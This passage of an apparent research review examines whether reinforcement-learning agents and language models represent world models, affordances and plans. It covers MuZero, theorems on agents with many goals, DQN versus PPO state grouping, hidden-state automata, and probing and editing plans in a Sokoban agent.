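The loss that trained MuZero also included the reconstruction error, so this study can't show what MuZero would have kept without it. It does show that keeping the observation hardly hurts performance. With the decoder, MuZero played slightly better in both board games and scored 359 in Breakout, compared with 383 without it.

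*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct test of value equivalence. It compares the total reward that MuZero's model predicts for a sequence of actions from a given state with the total those actions would actually earn. The tests covered 20 to 30 trained agents in each of three environments: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and playing Breakout. Errors were close to zero over short horizons but grew with the length of the sequence, even for the agent's own policy, so the model was not fully value equivalent. Errors were also larger for action sequences that the agent was unlikely to choose.

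He and colleagues then had the agents plan with the model. MuZero's search normally favours actions to which its policy gives a high probability. When the researchers made the search treat all actions equally, planning failed completely in the spacecraft task and in Breakout. Planning worked much better when they replaced the learned model with a perfect one. They conclude that the policy steers the search towards actions for which the model is accurate.

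This matters for affordances because they include actions that an agent could take but never does. MuZero's model was least accurate about unlikely actions, so we shouldn't expect it to represent everything the agent could do. The loss may not be the only cause, because the agents also had little data about actions they rarely took. He and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether a model that learns to reconstruct observations would do better on the same data.

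### Agents with many goals

The argument for merging states assumes a single reward function. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for an agent that can pursue many goals. It proves that if the agent is good enough at goals with many steps, its policy determines an approximate model of its environment.

The theorem assumes that:

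- the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions
- the agent can get from any state to any other
- the transition probabilities don't change over time
- the agent sees the full state and follows a deterministic policy.

A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, each of which the agent must achieve now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one example, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent must be competent at every goal up to depth n, in the sense that

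P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds),

where δ is the maximum failure rate. From the policy of any such agent, one can compute an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Suppose a door opens nine times in ten, so that P = 0.9. If an agent can handle goals of depth n = 101 and succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent, the error is at most 0.045. If it succeeds only half as often as the best agent, the bound rises only to 0.06. Depth matters more, because the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

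The estimate comes from giving the agent a series of choices. For example, to learn how often the door opens when the agent pulls it, a researcher sets a goal that involves pulling the door ten times. The agent chooses whether it will succeed if the door opens at most r times or if it opens more than r times. It has to commit with its first action, so the researcher can see which it chose.

The researcher raises r from zero and notes where the agent switches from betting on "more than r" openings to betting on "at most r". If the door opens with probability 0.9, a perfect agent switches at r = 9, because "more than eight" has a 74% chance and "at most nine" has a 65% chance. A perfect agent switches there only if the true probability is between about 0.84 and 0.93, and more pulls would narrow this range. An imperfect agent might switch too early or too late, but only where the two bets are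 so close in probability that choosing the wrong one loses little expected reward.

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of this procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none satisfied the theorem's assumption. But they performed well on average, and the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

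The requirement for several steps is essential, because Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal at all goals that concern only the next state while its policy reveals nothing about the transition probabilities. To open a door at the next step, the agent only needs to know that pulling works better than pushing. It would pull whether pulling worked 90% of the time and pushing 20%, or 60% and 50%. Knowing the best action for each immediate goal is useful information about affordances, but the agent doesn't need to know how likely that action is to succeed.

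### How the theorem bears on representations

The theorem is compatible with the argument for merging states because the two concern different agents. An agent whose only goal is to leave by the door can merge rooms A and C from the earlier example, but an agent that might also be given the goal of pushing something must distinguish them. Similarly, an agent that sometimes has to open cupboards must distinguish the cupboard door from the painted one.

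In general, an agent needs to distinguish two situations if any of its goals calls for different actions in them. It never needs to distinguish them if each action has the same results in both. The more varied its goals, the more closely the distinctions it needs match differences in what each action does. If this is right, varied goals matter more than reward as such, and an agent that maximizes a single score has less reason to represent affordances in general. The theorem also applies however a competent agent was trained, including by imitation, so it gives reward no special role.

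However, researchers may be able to recover a model from an agent's behaviour even if that model doesn't organize the agent's activations. In principle, a huge lookup table listing the right action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem without encoding any similarities between situations. Richens and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model, for example to plan.

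They do argue that a capable agent's activations must encode the model, since the policy is a function of the activations. This seems true only of the activations across many goals. The procedure combines the agent's answers to many choices, and the activations for any one choice need to contain only enough information to produce that answer. A probe on activations from a single situation and goal could therefore miss a model that the policy as a whole contains.

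The estimates can also be too imprecise for rare outcomes. For a door that opens 1% of the time, the agent of depth 101 and failure rate 0.1 gives an error bound of about 0.015, which is larger than the probability, so the estimate might not distinguish this door from one that never opens. The procedure can also miss knowledge that an agent uses badly, since an agent with an accurate model but poor planning would fail the competence requirement.

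### Randomness and hidden information

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose actions at random and agents that see only part of the state. For random choices, the proof requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that flips a coin between the two bets about the door would succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent without knowing anything about how often the door opens.

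Cifuentes also shows that competence at fewer goals is enough. The original statement of the theorem requires competence at every goal of depth n, and the number of these goals grows doubly exponentially with n. The new proof needs only goals that combine two alternatives. The number of these goals grows singly exponentially, and the error shrinks faster than in the original proof, in proportion to log n / n. Richens and colleagues had already noted that their proof uses only a small subset of the goals.

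When an agent can't see the full state, a researcher can't easily put it back in the same situation to offer another choice. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, solve this by assuming that the environment can restart, so that the researcher can recreate the same history. They prove that an agent that is optimal on a rich enough set of goals must contain a model that predicts its observations. If the history is recreated only approximately, this adds a small, bounded error but takes far fewer attempts. The model predicts what the agent will see after acting, so it can merge two hidden states that always look the same to the agent.

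### Partial models and affordances

An agent may not need a model of every action. Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) adapt the theorem to partial world models, which predict the results of only those actions that are affordances. Their agent can also fail badly at some tasks. Its probability of success may fall short of the best possible by more than ζ, but the chance of this on any given task is at most δ. The typical error of the recovered model is then

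φ = ½ √( (1 + ζ) / (n(1 − ζ)) ),

and the probability that the error is at least φ + ε is at most ρⁿᵉ / (1 − ρ), where the exponent is n times ε and ρ = 2√(δ(1 − δ)). For n = 100, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, φ is about 0.055, and the chance of an error of 0.105 or more is at most 0.04%.

The theorem connects competence to knowledge of what afforded actions do. But it takes the set of affordances as given, and doesn't show that one could recover the set from the agent's policy. An agent could satisfy the theorem without distinguishing affordances from other actions.

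Khetarpal and colleagues also explain why that separation would be useful. If a task requires one specific sequence of L actions, a random search over all N actions takes about Nᴸ attempts, while a search over only k affordances takes about kᴸ. With 20 actions, four affordances and a sequence of five, that is 1,024 attempts instead of 3.2 million. But the search never succeeds if the affordances leave out a necessary action, so they give a method that occasionally tries other actions.

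They illustrated this with a language model and a simulated robot arm that had to move blocks close together. In one condition, the language model predicted the result of any action the search considered. In the other, it first listed the possible actions and predicted the results of only those. With three blocks, the search over all actions never completed the task within ten steps, while the search over listed actions took five steps on average. When a program supplied the correct list, the search took two steps. With seven blocks, the average reward rose from −0.84 to 0.21, though these averages come from only four runs each.

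The experiment shows that a language model can list affordances well enough to improve planning, although the prompts included rules such as that a block can move only when nothing is on top of it. The researchers didn't use the theorem's method of extracting a model from the agent's choices, or examine the language model's activations.

### Affordances as predictions

An action is an affordance if its actual results are close enough to the intended ones. Checking this requires the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which are predictions of what the action will do. An agent that knew these probabilities and had a list of intents could work out all its affordances, but it couldn't recover the probabilities from the affordances. If it knew only that opening a door is an affordance at ε = 0.2, it could infer that the door opens at least 80% of the time, but not whether the figure is 85%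 or 95%. So an affordance is a prediction of an action's outcome with some of the detail removed.

Removing detail can make predictions easier to reuse. Vereecken and colleagues prove that an agent can carry optimal behaviour over to a new task if it describes states by outcomes that matter for reward but don't depend on the task. They assume that in both tasks a fixed plan works as well as reacting to each state.

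A network trained only to predict could therefore group situations by affordance, especially if it sees the agent's actions. But it must also predict everything else in the observation, so affordances may account for only a small part of the differences between its activations.

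## Do agents trained by reward group situations by action?

We can't tell from theory how a reward-trained network will group situations, partly because there are several ways to learn from reward. Halvagal and colleagues compared two of them in a simulated version of a maze that neuroscientists had used to study mice. Each agent saw an image of the maze from above and had to make six two-way choices correctly to reach the goal, where it received a reward of 1. The two networks had the same layers up to their outputs.

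One agent learned by DQN (deep Q-network). DQN estimates each possible move's action value, which is the total reward expected after making that move, and picks the move with the highest estimate. The other agent learned by PPO (proximal policy optimization), a policy-gradient method. PPO directly adjusts the probabilities of the moves, making those that turn out better than expected more likely. It also estimates the value of each state, but only to set that expectation.

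### Two learning rules in one maze

Both agents solved the maze, but they grouped its states differently. PPO's network produced similar activations for states with the same best move. DQN's network produced similar activations for MDP-symmetric states, such as matching positions in two side branches that are mirror images of each other. Neither network showed much of the other's grouping. MDP symmetry can't explain PPO's grouping because, as noted earlier, too few of the pairs with the same best move were MDP-symmetric.

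The methods probably differ because DQN has to estimate values accurately, and in this maze the states with equal values are largely the MDP-symmetric ones. PPO mainly has to choose the right move. Its value estimates were less accurate than DQN's, and it still grouped states by action even in the layers used only to estimate value.

DQN and PPO also learn from different data. DQN stores old experience and learns from it repeatedly, while PPO learns only from what its current policy does. To control for this, the researchers trained an agent with Deep SARSA(n), which estimates action values but learns only from its current policy's behaviour. They used a smaller maze with four levels of choices and retrained DQN and PPO in it. The Deep SARSA(n) agent grouped states by MDP symmetry and only weakly by best move, so the objective seems to matter more than the source of the data.

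The main comparison used one trained network per method, which would be weak evidence by itself, but the same difference appeared in the smaller maze. In both agents, the grouping emerged before performance peaked, so it was not an effect of continued training after the agent had mastered the maze.

### Why a policy network merges states by action

*Imitate Optimal Policy* (2025) offers a mathematical reason for PPO's grouping. It describes a pattern called action collapse, which appears in policy-gradient networks under certain constraints. In the last layer before the output, the activations for all states with the same best action converge on a single average, and the variation around that average shrinks to zero. The averages for different actions also spread out as evenly as possible. With K actions, the cosine similarity between any two of the centred averages is then

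−1 / (K − 1),

which is −1/3 for the four moves in the maze and −1 when there are only two actions. The paper proves that this happens if the weights of the output layer are held fixed in the matching arrangement from the start. The proof concerns only the last layer, so it doesn't explain why PPO's network grouped maze states by action in earlier layers as well.

Action collapse resembles neural collapse, which occurs in networks trained to classify labelled examples. A policy trained by imitation is also a classifier, with the demonstrator's actions as its labels, so it should be prone to the same collapse without any reward. PPO may therefore have grouped states by action because it had to output actions, rather than because it was trained on reward. Halvagal and colleagues did not include an imitator, so their experiment can't rule this out.

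### Chosen actions or possible ones?

PPO grouped cells by the best action. Halvagal and colleagues did not measure grouping by the set of possible actions. The two groupings are easy to confuse here because cells that share a best move tend to share possible moves too. If the best move in two cells is "up", for example, the agent can move up from both.

The maze could separate the effect of possible moves from that of chosen moves. In a straight horizontal corridor, the agent can move left or right, but walls block it from moving up or down. Two such cells allow the same moves even if the best move is left in one and right in the other. If PPO's activations were more similar for these two cells than for a horizontal and a vertical corridor, then possible moves would influence the representation as well as chosen ones. The comparison could use the same activations with new labels, without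 further training.

In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. Both pushes are possible in every state, so any separation of states by push must reflect the agent's choice. Halvagal and colleagues found a strong separation of this kind in the network trained with PPO. States that called for the same push had similar activations, and states that called for opposite pushes had activations with negative similarity, as one would expect if the two groups had moved to opposite sides of their average.

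DQN's network showed this separation too, so the contrast between the two methods was weaker than in the maze, where DQN had barely grouped states by action. Still, only DQN's network gave mirror-image states more similar activations than random pairs, even though mirror-image states normally call for opposite pushes.

The third test used the video game Pong. The researchers took networks that others had trained and mirrored the screen from top to bottom. In DQN's network, a screen and its mirror image had slightly more similar activations than random pairs of screens, but the network did not group screens by action. PPO's network did, but only in layers close to the output. The CartPole and Pong tests used only mirror images, so they could have missed other kinds of MDP symmetry. Across the three tasks, PPO's grouping by chosen action is the more consistent finding, and the absence of such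 grouping in DQN is less certain.

In a different navigation task, agents chose different routes when the same routes were available. Liu and Borisyuk (2024), in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents to reach an unmarked goal in a square arena. The agent could always take a long route, and in some episodes a gap in a wall provided a shortcut. The researchers recorded activations in a layer of 64 units that carries memory from one step to the next, and measured how far the activations before the agent entered the long route were from those before it entered the shortcut.

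The distance grew over training, and agents with a larger distance used the shortcut more. This relationship held when the analysis covered only episodes with the shortcut open. In those episodes both routes were available and no pink wall filled the gap, so neither availability nor the sight of the wall can explain why the activations differed. The choice of route is a plausible explanation, but the agent's location could also have contributed, because the two sets of positions overlapped but weren't identical, and a layer with memory also reflects where the agent has just been.

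### Moving to a new game

A network that groups states by chosen action might have trouble when the task changes and the old choices no longer apply. Halvagal and colleagues tested this with the Atari games Breakout, Space Invaders and Pong. They trained an agent on one game for 10 million steps, replaced its output layer, trained it on another game, and compared its score with that of an agent trained only on the second game. They ran each combination three times.

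DQN scored higher after pretraining in five of the six pairings of games, and PPO in one. Only the largest of DQN's gains, from 4.15 to 5.45 at Breakout after Space Invaders, exceeded the standard deviation of the scores without pretraining. DQN's biggest change was a drop from 11.78 to 5.89 at Pong after Space Invaders.

Halvagal and colleagues suggest that symmetry explains that loss, because Space Invaders is symmetric from left to right and Pong from top to bottom. Yet Breakout is also symmetric from left to right, and DQN played Pong slightly better after Breakout, scoring 12.69. They describe the link between symmetry and transfer as a correlation. To test it, they propose training PPO with an extra loss term that makes it represent MDP symmetry, then checking whether it transfers better.

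### A language model in the maze

Halvagal and colleagues also gave a small version of the maze to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open-weight language model. They described 15 locations and the connections between them in the prompt, and asked the model to navigate from a given location to a fixed goal. The researchers numbered the locations at random so that the model could not infer the layout from the numbers. They tried six formats for the description, including a shuffled list of connections and a tree drawn in text characters, and compared the model's activations for different starting locations.

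Locations with the same best move had similar activations in all six formats, from early layers onwards. Grouping by MDP symmetry depended on the format. Locations at the same depth in the tree tend to have similar activations anyway, so the researchers looked for similarity beyond what depth explained. It was clear when the prompt drew the tree, less clear when the prompt listed the connections in order from the root, and absent in the formats that hid the tree's structure.

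The model received no reward for solving this maze, and its weights did not change. A network can therefore group situations by action in a task presented only as a description. Reward may still have played a part, since developers commonly use reinforcement learning to refine language models after pretraining. Testing the same model before and after such refinement would help, but Halvagal and colleagues leave this for future work. Also, two locations labeled with the best move "east" both have an exit to the east, so part of their similarity could come from their exits.

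### Separate networks for acting and evaluating

PPO trains an actor, which outputs the probability of each action, and a critic, which estimates the value of the state. In the maze, the two shared most of a network, so the features one required could have obscured the features the other required. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) gave the actor and critic separate networks and trained them with PPO on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels.

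They measured mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The table shows how the information in each network's activations changed compared with a shared network.

| What the activations carry information about | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the state | +37% | +41% |
| Which action the agent took between two consecutive steps | +23% | −48% |
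| Whether two sets of activations come from consecutive steps | −96% | +324% |

The actor's network specialized in actions, and the critic's in value and in how one situation leads to the next. Garcin and colleagues illustrate why with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The episode ends early if it accepts a defective part. The most compact representation that lets the actor perform perfectly has only two states, one for "accept" and one for "reject". The critic has to predict future reward, which depends on how many parts are left. An agent with only the critic's most compact representation couldn't tell good parts from bad ones, and would do best to reject everything.

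In this example the actor's ideal representation contains no information about which actions are possible, because the agent can always either accept or reject. But "ideal" means the smallest representation that doesn't reduce performance, and training doesn't necessarily produce it. Mutual information also measures what a network encodes, not what organizes its representations. The Procgen results therefore agree with the maze experiment about the kind of information an actor tends to encode, but they don't show that actions determine which situations are represented similarly.

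As the table shows, the actor's network had 37% more information about value than a shared network, which is surprising because the actor no longer had to estimate value. Garcin and colleagues attribute this to the agent's experience. The critic's estimates influence how the policy changes, and the policy then leads the agent to situations that contain more information about value. The fraction of that information that the actor's network retained did not change significantly.

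They also added other objectives to the actor's training. In these games, training it to predict what happens next generally increased the information about actions in its representation and reduced the other three quantities. An objective that arranged activations by differences in value mostly had the opposite effect, and usually lowered the scores.

Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, studied the critic of a PPO agent in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They changed a single detail of a game state and recorded how the critic's estimate of expected reward changed. They conclude that the critic forms a world model after long training. Their method shows which details affect that estimate, but a critic can respond correctly to a detail without representing the specific state that an action would lead to.

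### Does reward teach an agent the state it needs?

In most of these tasks, the agent could see what it needed to choose an action. When that information is hidden, the agent has to infer it from what has happened so far. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) tested whether reward leads agents to make this inference.

Each task was a finite automaton, an abstract machine with a few states that changes state each time it reads a symbol. In the parity task, the symbols were 0 and 1, and the state was whether the number of 1s so far was even or odd. At each step, the agent had a 50% chance of picking the symbol; otherwise the environment picked it at random. The agent saw every symbol but never the state, and it received a reward of 1 only if the number of 1s was even at the end.

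Allchin divided each agent's success rate by the best possible rate. In the parity task, an agent that picks the last symbol can always finish on an even count, but if the environment picks it, the agent has a 50% chance of success. Each picks last half the time, so the best possible success rate is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. An agent that picks symbols at random succeeds half the time, so its score is 0.5 / 0.75 = 0.67.

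The hidden state determines an affordance here. If the agent picks the last symbol, a 0 makes the final count even only if the current count is even, and a 1 does so only if the current count is odd. An agent that has lost track of whether the count is even or odd can't know which symbol will work.

To test whether agents had learned the state, Allchin trained linear probes on their activations and measured how much the probe beat guessing the most common state. The agents used a recurrent network, which carries memory from step to step. When Allchin trained the same kind of network directly on the correct states, it identified them perfectly, so any failure by the agents was a failure to learn. In the directly trained network, the probe's advantage was about 0.46 for parity and 0.60 for mod-3, a second task where the agent must make a binary number divisible by 3.

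Allchin compared PPO with A2C, a simpler policy-gradient method. Allchin also compared crediting every step equally for the final reward with giving earlier steps less credit. Each figure is an average of five runs.

| Method | Credit | Parity score | Parity probe advantage | Mod-3 score | Mod-3 probe advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | – | 0.67 | – | 0.48 | – |
| A2C | Equal | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
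| A2C | Less for earlier steps | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| PPO | Equal | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| PPO | Less for earlier steps | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.21 |

With equal credit, A2C did no better than chance on parity and barely better on mod-3, and the probes found almost no information about the state. PPO scored higher and learned more of the state, but still much less than the network could hold. With five times as much training, A2C's score on mod-3 rose to 0.95 and the probe's advantage to 0.34, but its results on parity did not change.

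### Tasks that never forget

Parity, meaning whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd, is hard to track because no symbol lets an agent forget the earlier ones. A 1 swaps even and odd, a 0 leaves them as they are, and the same symbol never takes two different states to the same next state. Allchin calls a machine with this property a permutation automaton. By contrast, an agent checking whether a binary number is even can forget every digit but the last.

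Allchin generated 153 new automata and trained PPO on each of them five times. An agent failed the state probe if, averaged over the five runs, the probe closed less than half of the gap between the accuracy of guessing the most common state and perfect accuracy. Agents failed on 86 of the 103 permutation automata and 20 of the 50 others. Almost all of the failures remained when Allchin replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, so nonlinear encoding of the state probably doesn't explain them. Allchin deliberately included many permutation automata, so these numbers don't show how often agents fail in general. PPO learned Mod-3 well, although it is also a permutation automaton.

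Allchin's proposed explanation is that reward carries little information about early actions in such tasks. In parity, a single random symbol after the agent's choice makes even and odd equally likely, whatever the agent did. Allchin proves that the learning signal for an action with s steps still to go is at most proportional to

(c + (1 − c)σ)ˢ,

where c is the probability that the agent picks a symbol and σ is the fraction of the difference between states that survives one random symbol. For parity σ is 0, so with c = 0.5 and ten steps to go the factor is about 0.001. For a similar task with division by 5, σ is about 0.81 and the factor is 0.37. The proof assumes that the agent's later actions don't respond to earlier symbols, which fits an agent at the start of training but not one that has learned to react.

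Agents that didn't learn the state usually didn't learn the task either. In the 106 automata where the probe failed, the median score was 0.48, and only two scores reached 0.85. These failures therefore don't show that agents commonly succeed without knowing the state, and they are what one would expect if success requires knowing which actions will work.

Other agents encoded the state but acted badly. In a task where the sequence had to end in 1000, the probe's advantage was 0.62 but the score was only 0.41. In a similar task, where the sequence had to end in 101, Allchin edited the activations along the probe's direction to test whether the agent's action would change as the new state required. The action changed as required in 4% to 47% of cases, depending on the training run, compared with 4% to 7% for edits in a random direction. Some agents therefore used the encoded state, while others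 seem to have made little use of it.

### Adding prediction or a new action

Allchin then added a second objective, predicting the current symbol. This did not help on parity or mod-3, where the environment's symbols are random and contain no information about the state.

The next version, which used division by 5, gave the agent one extra symbol per step. The symbol identified the hidden state 10% of the time and was random otherwise. The agent had to predict the symbol before seeing it. The score rose to 0.93 and the probe's advantage to 0.47, compared with 0.50 and 0.14 when the extra symbol was always random.

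Most of the improvement came from seeing the informative symbols. Without the prediction objective, the agent still scored 0.90, with a probe advantage of 0.38. The objective helped more on sequences longer than those in training, raising the score from 0.61 to 0.80. So a predictive objective can help an agent learn hidden state, but only if what it predicts depends on that state.

Allchin also added an action that left the state unchanged, which raised the score on the original division-by-5 task from 0.50 to 0.89 and the probe's advantage from 0.17 to 0.27. The agent could now steer the automaton to a good state and hold it there whenever it had control.

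Qwen2.5-3B, a pretrained language model, already encoded the hidden state of a short division-by-7 task before Allchin trained it on the task with PPO. Probes could identify the state with a balanced accuracy of 0.87, against 0.14 for chance. During training, five of six runs came close to the best possible reward at some point, and four of those then fell below random play. In one run that had collapsed, the reward was 6% of the best possible but the probe still scored 0.78, so the model was acting poorly even though it still had the information it needed.

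*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) reports a much closer link between performance and knowledge in agents that pursue many goals, unlike Allchin's agents, which each had one. Its method, P-learning, starts with a guessed model of the environment and adjusts it until it is consistent with the agent's action values. The better an agent performed, the more accurate the recovered model was, with a rank correlation of 0.98. This fits the theoretical argument that varied goals force an agent to learn what its actions do. As in that theory, the model need not be visible in the agent's activations for any one situation.

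### What the agent has experienced

Reward also affects representations indirectly, by changing where an agent goes. The predictive agents of Shilova and colleagues show this effect in a version of the mouse maze. At each exploratory step, an agent could switch to seeking reward, and the agents differed only in their probability of switching. Training used reward only as a prediction target, along with the next location.

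Averaged over 30 runs, the agents that explored more had better organized representations on three measures. As these agents moved through the maze, their activations followed the order of depth more closely and traced smoother paths. Their representations also separated moves towards the entrance more clearly from moves away from it.

The last measure is close to a grouping by action, because an agent moves towards the entrance by choosing "back" and away from it by choosing "left" or "right". Some separation is expected because the network receives the chosen action as an input, but the reward-seeking agents' networks received it too and separated the moves less well. In this case, training the network only to predict produced a grouping related to action, and narrow pursuit of reward weakened it.

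Too much reward-seeking also made agents worse at finding the reward. The fastest agents had a 2.5% to 5% chance of switching to reward-seeking at each exploratory step. Agents that switched much more often repeated a few paths, learned the other connections poorly, and often failed to predict the reward at its actual location.

Shilova and colleagues then trained the same predictive network on the recorded paths of real mice. Networks trained on more varied paths had representations like those of the exploring agents. This is only a correlation, since nobody controlled how much each mouse explored, and it concerns the networks rather than the mice's brains.

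This maze could also be used to test for affordances directly. The agent can go left, right or back at most junctions, but only back at the 64 dead ends. Comparing dead ends with junctions could show whether the network groups locations by the moves they allow. The test would have to control for depth, because all the dead ends are at the deepest level.

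## What do the internal plans of game agents consist of?

In the maze, PPO's network grouped situations by the agent's next move. Reward-trained agents can also represent moves they will make much later. The most detailed evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, decoded an agent's planned moves from its activations, then changed its behavior by editing those activations.

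### The game and the network

A Sokoban level is an eight-by-eight grid with walls, four boxes and four targets. The agent moves up, down, left or right and has to get every box onto a target. When it walks into a box, the box moves one square ahead if that square is free. The agent can't pull boxes. To push a box to the right, it therefore has to reach the square on the box's left, and the square on the box's right must not contain a wall or another box.

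These conditions determine which pushes are affordances. A push can be possible and still make the level unsolvable, because a box pushed into a corner can never be moved out. Sokoban therefore makes it fairly easy to distinguish what the agent can do, what it will do and what it should do.

The agent gets a reward of 10 for completing the level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target. It loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and a small amount at every step. Its network is a DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM) with three layers of memory. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the grid and updates them mainly from the numbers for that square and its neighbours. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. The agent is model-free, meaning its designers gave it no component for predicting the next board and no search procedure. After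 250 million moves of training, it solved 97.3% of new levels.

### Arrows on squares

Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent would plan in terms of individual squares. They trained linear probes for two concepts, the direction from which the agent will next step onto a square and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Each concept has five possible labels: up, down, left, right and never. The labels depend on the agent's later behaviour, so the researchers could assign them only after each episode ended.

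The table shows F1 scores averaged over the five labels. Some probes read the activations for one square and others for a three-by-three patch. The baseline probes read the same squares of the board instead of the network's activations.

| Concept | Squares the probe reads | Network, layers 1, 2 and 3 | Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's next approach | 1 | 0.80, 0.86, 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent's next approach | 9 | 0.88, 0.89, 0.90 | 0.46 |
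| Next push of a box | 1 | 0.87, 0.93, 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Next push of a box | 9 | 0.94, 0.95, 0.94 | 0.52 |

The one-square baseline is weak because a probe that sees one square of the board can tell a wall from a box but has no information about the surroundings, so it nearly always predicts "never". The nine-square baseline is a fairer comparison, and probes on the network's activations still outperform it by a wide margin. Using nine squares instead of one improves predictions from the activations much less than predictions from the board, which suggests that the network stores the plan for each square at that square's position in its activations.

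An untrained DRC would be a better control, since it would also mix in information from neighbouring squares. Bush and colleagues ran a similar control by training new probes on earlier versions of the agent. The probes' scores rose mostly early in training, so the architecture alone doesn't explain them.

The agent's plan seems to be more like a map with arrows on it than a list of moves such as "left, left, up". The map shows where each box will go, but often not which box the agent will move first. To test for a list, the researchers trained probes on a layer's activations for the whole board to predict the action one to ten steps ahead. These probes did only somewhat better than probes trained on the board itself.

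An arrow that means "push right from here" resembles an affordance because it links an action to a place, but the label records what the agent later did. The label "never" applies both to walls, which the agent can't enter, and to open floor that it could cross but doesn't. Even a perfect probe for these labels would therefore not show whether the network distinguishes impossible moves from possible moves that the agent doesn't plan to make.

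### How a plan forms

Bush and colleagues watched plans develop by reading the arrows at successive ticks. Chains of arrows, often for several boxes at once, grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they met. This resembles bidirectional search, which saves computation by working from both ends of a problem.

The plans also improved with time. The researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a level, which gave it 15 extra ticks of computation. Over those ticks, the arrows became better predictions of what it later did.

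They then built levels where one box starts beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns an immediate reward but blocks the corridor. With a corridor two squares long, the agent solved at least half the levels without extra time. With a corridor of 14 squares, it had to stand still for three steps to solve that many. One would expect this if the plan has to extend backward from the far end before it can affect the first push.

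The agent also learns to take extra steps that give it time to plan. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a similar agent for two billion steps and noticed that it sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, despite the penalty for each step. Its plans were worse than usual when it began a circle, with an F1 score of 51% compared with 68% at the same point in other episodes. They then improved faster than usual while it walked. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps removed about 75% of the circles that began early in a level.

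### Rewriting the plan

To test whether the arrows affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues edited them. Adding the probe's weights for the label "right" to a square's activations should make the network treat that square as having an arrow to the right. They made 200 levels with a short and a long route for walking to the boxes, and 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box. Without edits, the agent took the short route. The researchers added the weights for "never" to the squares of the short route and the weights for an arrow at the start of the long one. They counted the edit as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

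| Edited layer | Walking route: probe weights | Walking route: random weights | Box route: probe weights | Box route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Similar edits also helped the agent. In another 200 levels with corridors, the agent always blocked the entrance unless it had extra time. Adding an arrow that led into the corridor, or one that moved the first box out of the way, let it solve levels it would otherwise have failed.

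These results help distinguish plans from affordances. The long route was possible all along, so an arrow that meant only "a push to the right is possible here" would have given the agent no reason to prefer it. The arrows act more like decisions. The "never" edits are harder to interpret, because an agent that treated the short route as blocked would also take the long one. When the researchers added only arrows, without the "never" edits, success fell much more for walking routes than for box routes. The evidence that arrows are decisions is therefore stronger for boxes than for the agent's own path.

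Edits work less reliably in ordinary difficult levels. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues tried to redirect single moves in levels from the hardest standard set. Editing a box arrow had the intended effect in 49.3% of cases, and editing an agent arrow in only 7.1%. The rate for agent arrows may be low partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves when it was.

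### Pushes that are possible but unplanned

These two studies give indirect evidence about whether the agent also represents pushes that it could make but doesn't plan to, because none of their probes used possible pushes as labels.

In several of Bush and colleagues' examples, the agent dropped a plan that it could not carry out. The arrows at first sent a box through a narrow corridor, although the agent could not reach the side it would have to push from. A few ticks or steps later, a longer route had replaced them. The network must therefore use some information about whether a push is feasible, including where the agent can stand. But once the arrows have gone, the probe gives an impossible push the same label as an unattractive one.

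The researchers also removed a wall partway through some levels, which opened a shorter route for a box. The plan switched to the new route in three of their five examples and stayed the same in the other two, so a push can become possible without appearing in the plan. The plan can also include pushes that are impossible. When the researchers removed the agent from the board, the plan still contained routes from boxes to targets.

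Moves that would trap a box are possible but bad. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues report that their edits seemed to change a box's direction only when the new push would not trap it in an obvious way. They therefore added a more generous measure, which tries all three alternative directions and counts a success if any works without trapping the box. The success rate was 82.5% on this measure, compared with 49.3% on the original one.

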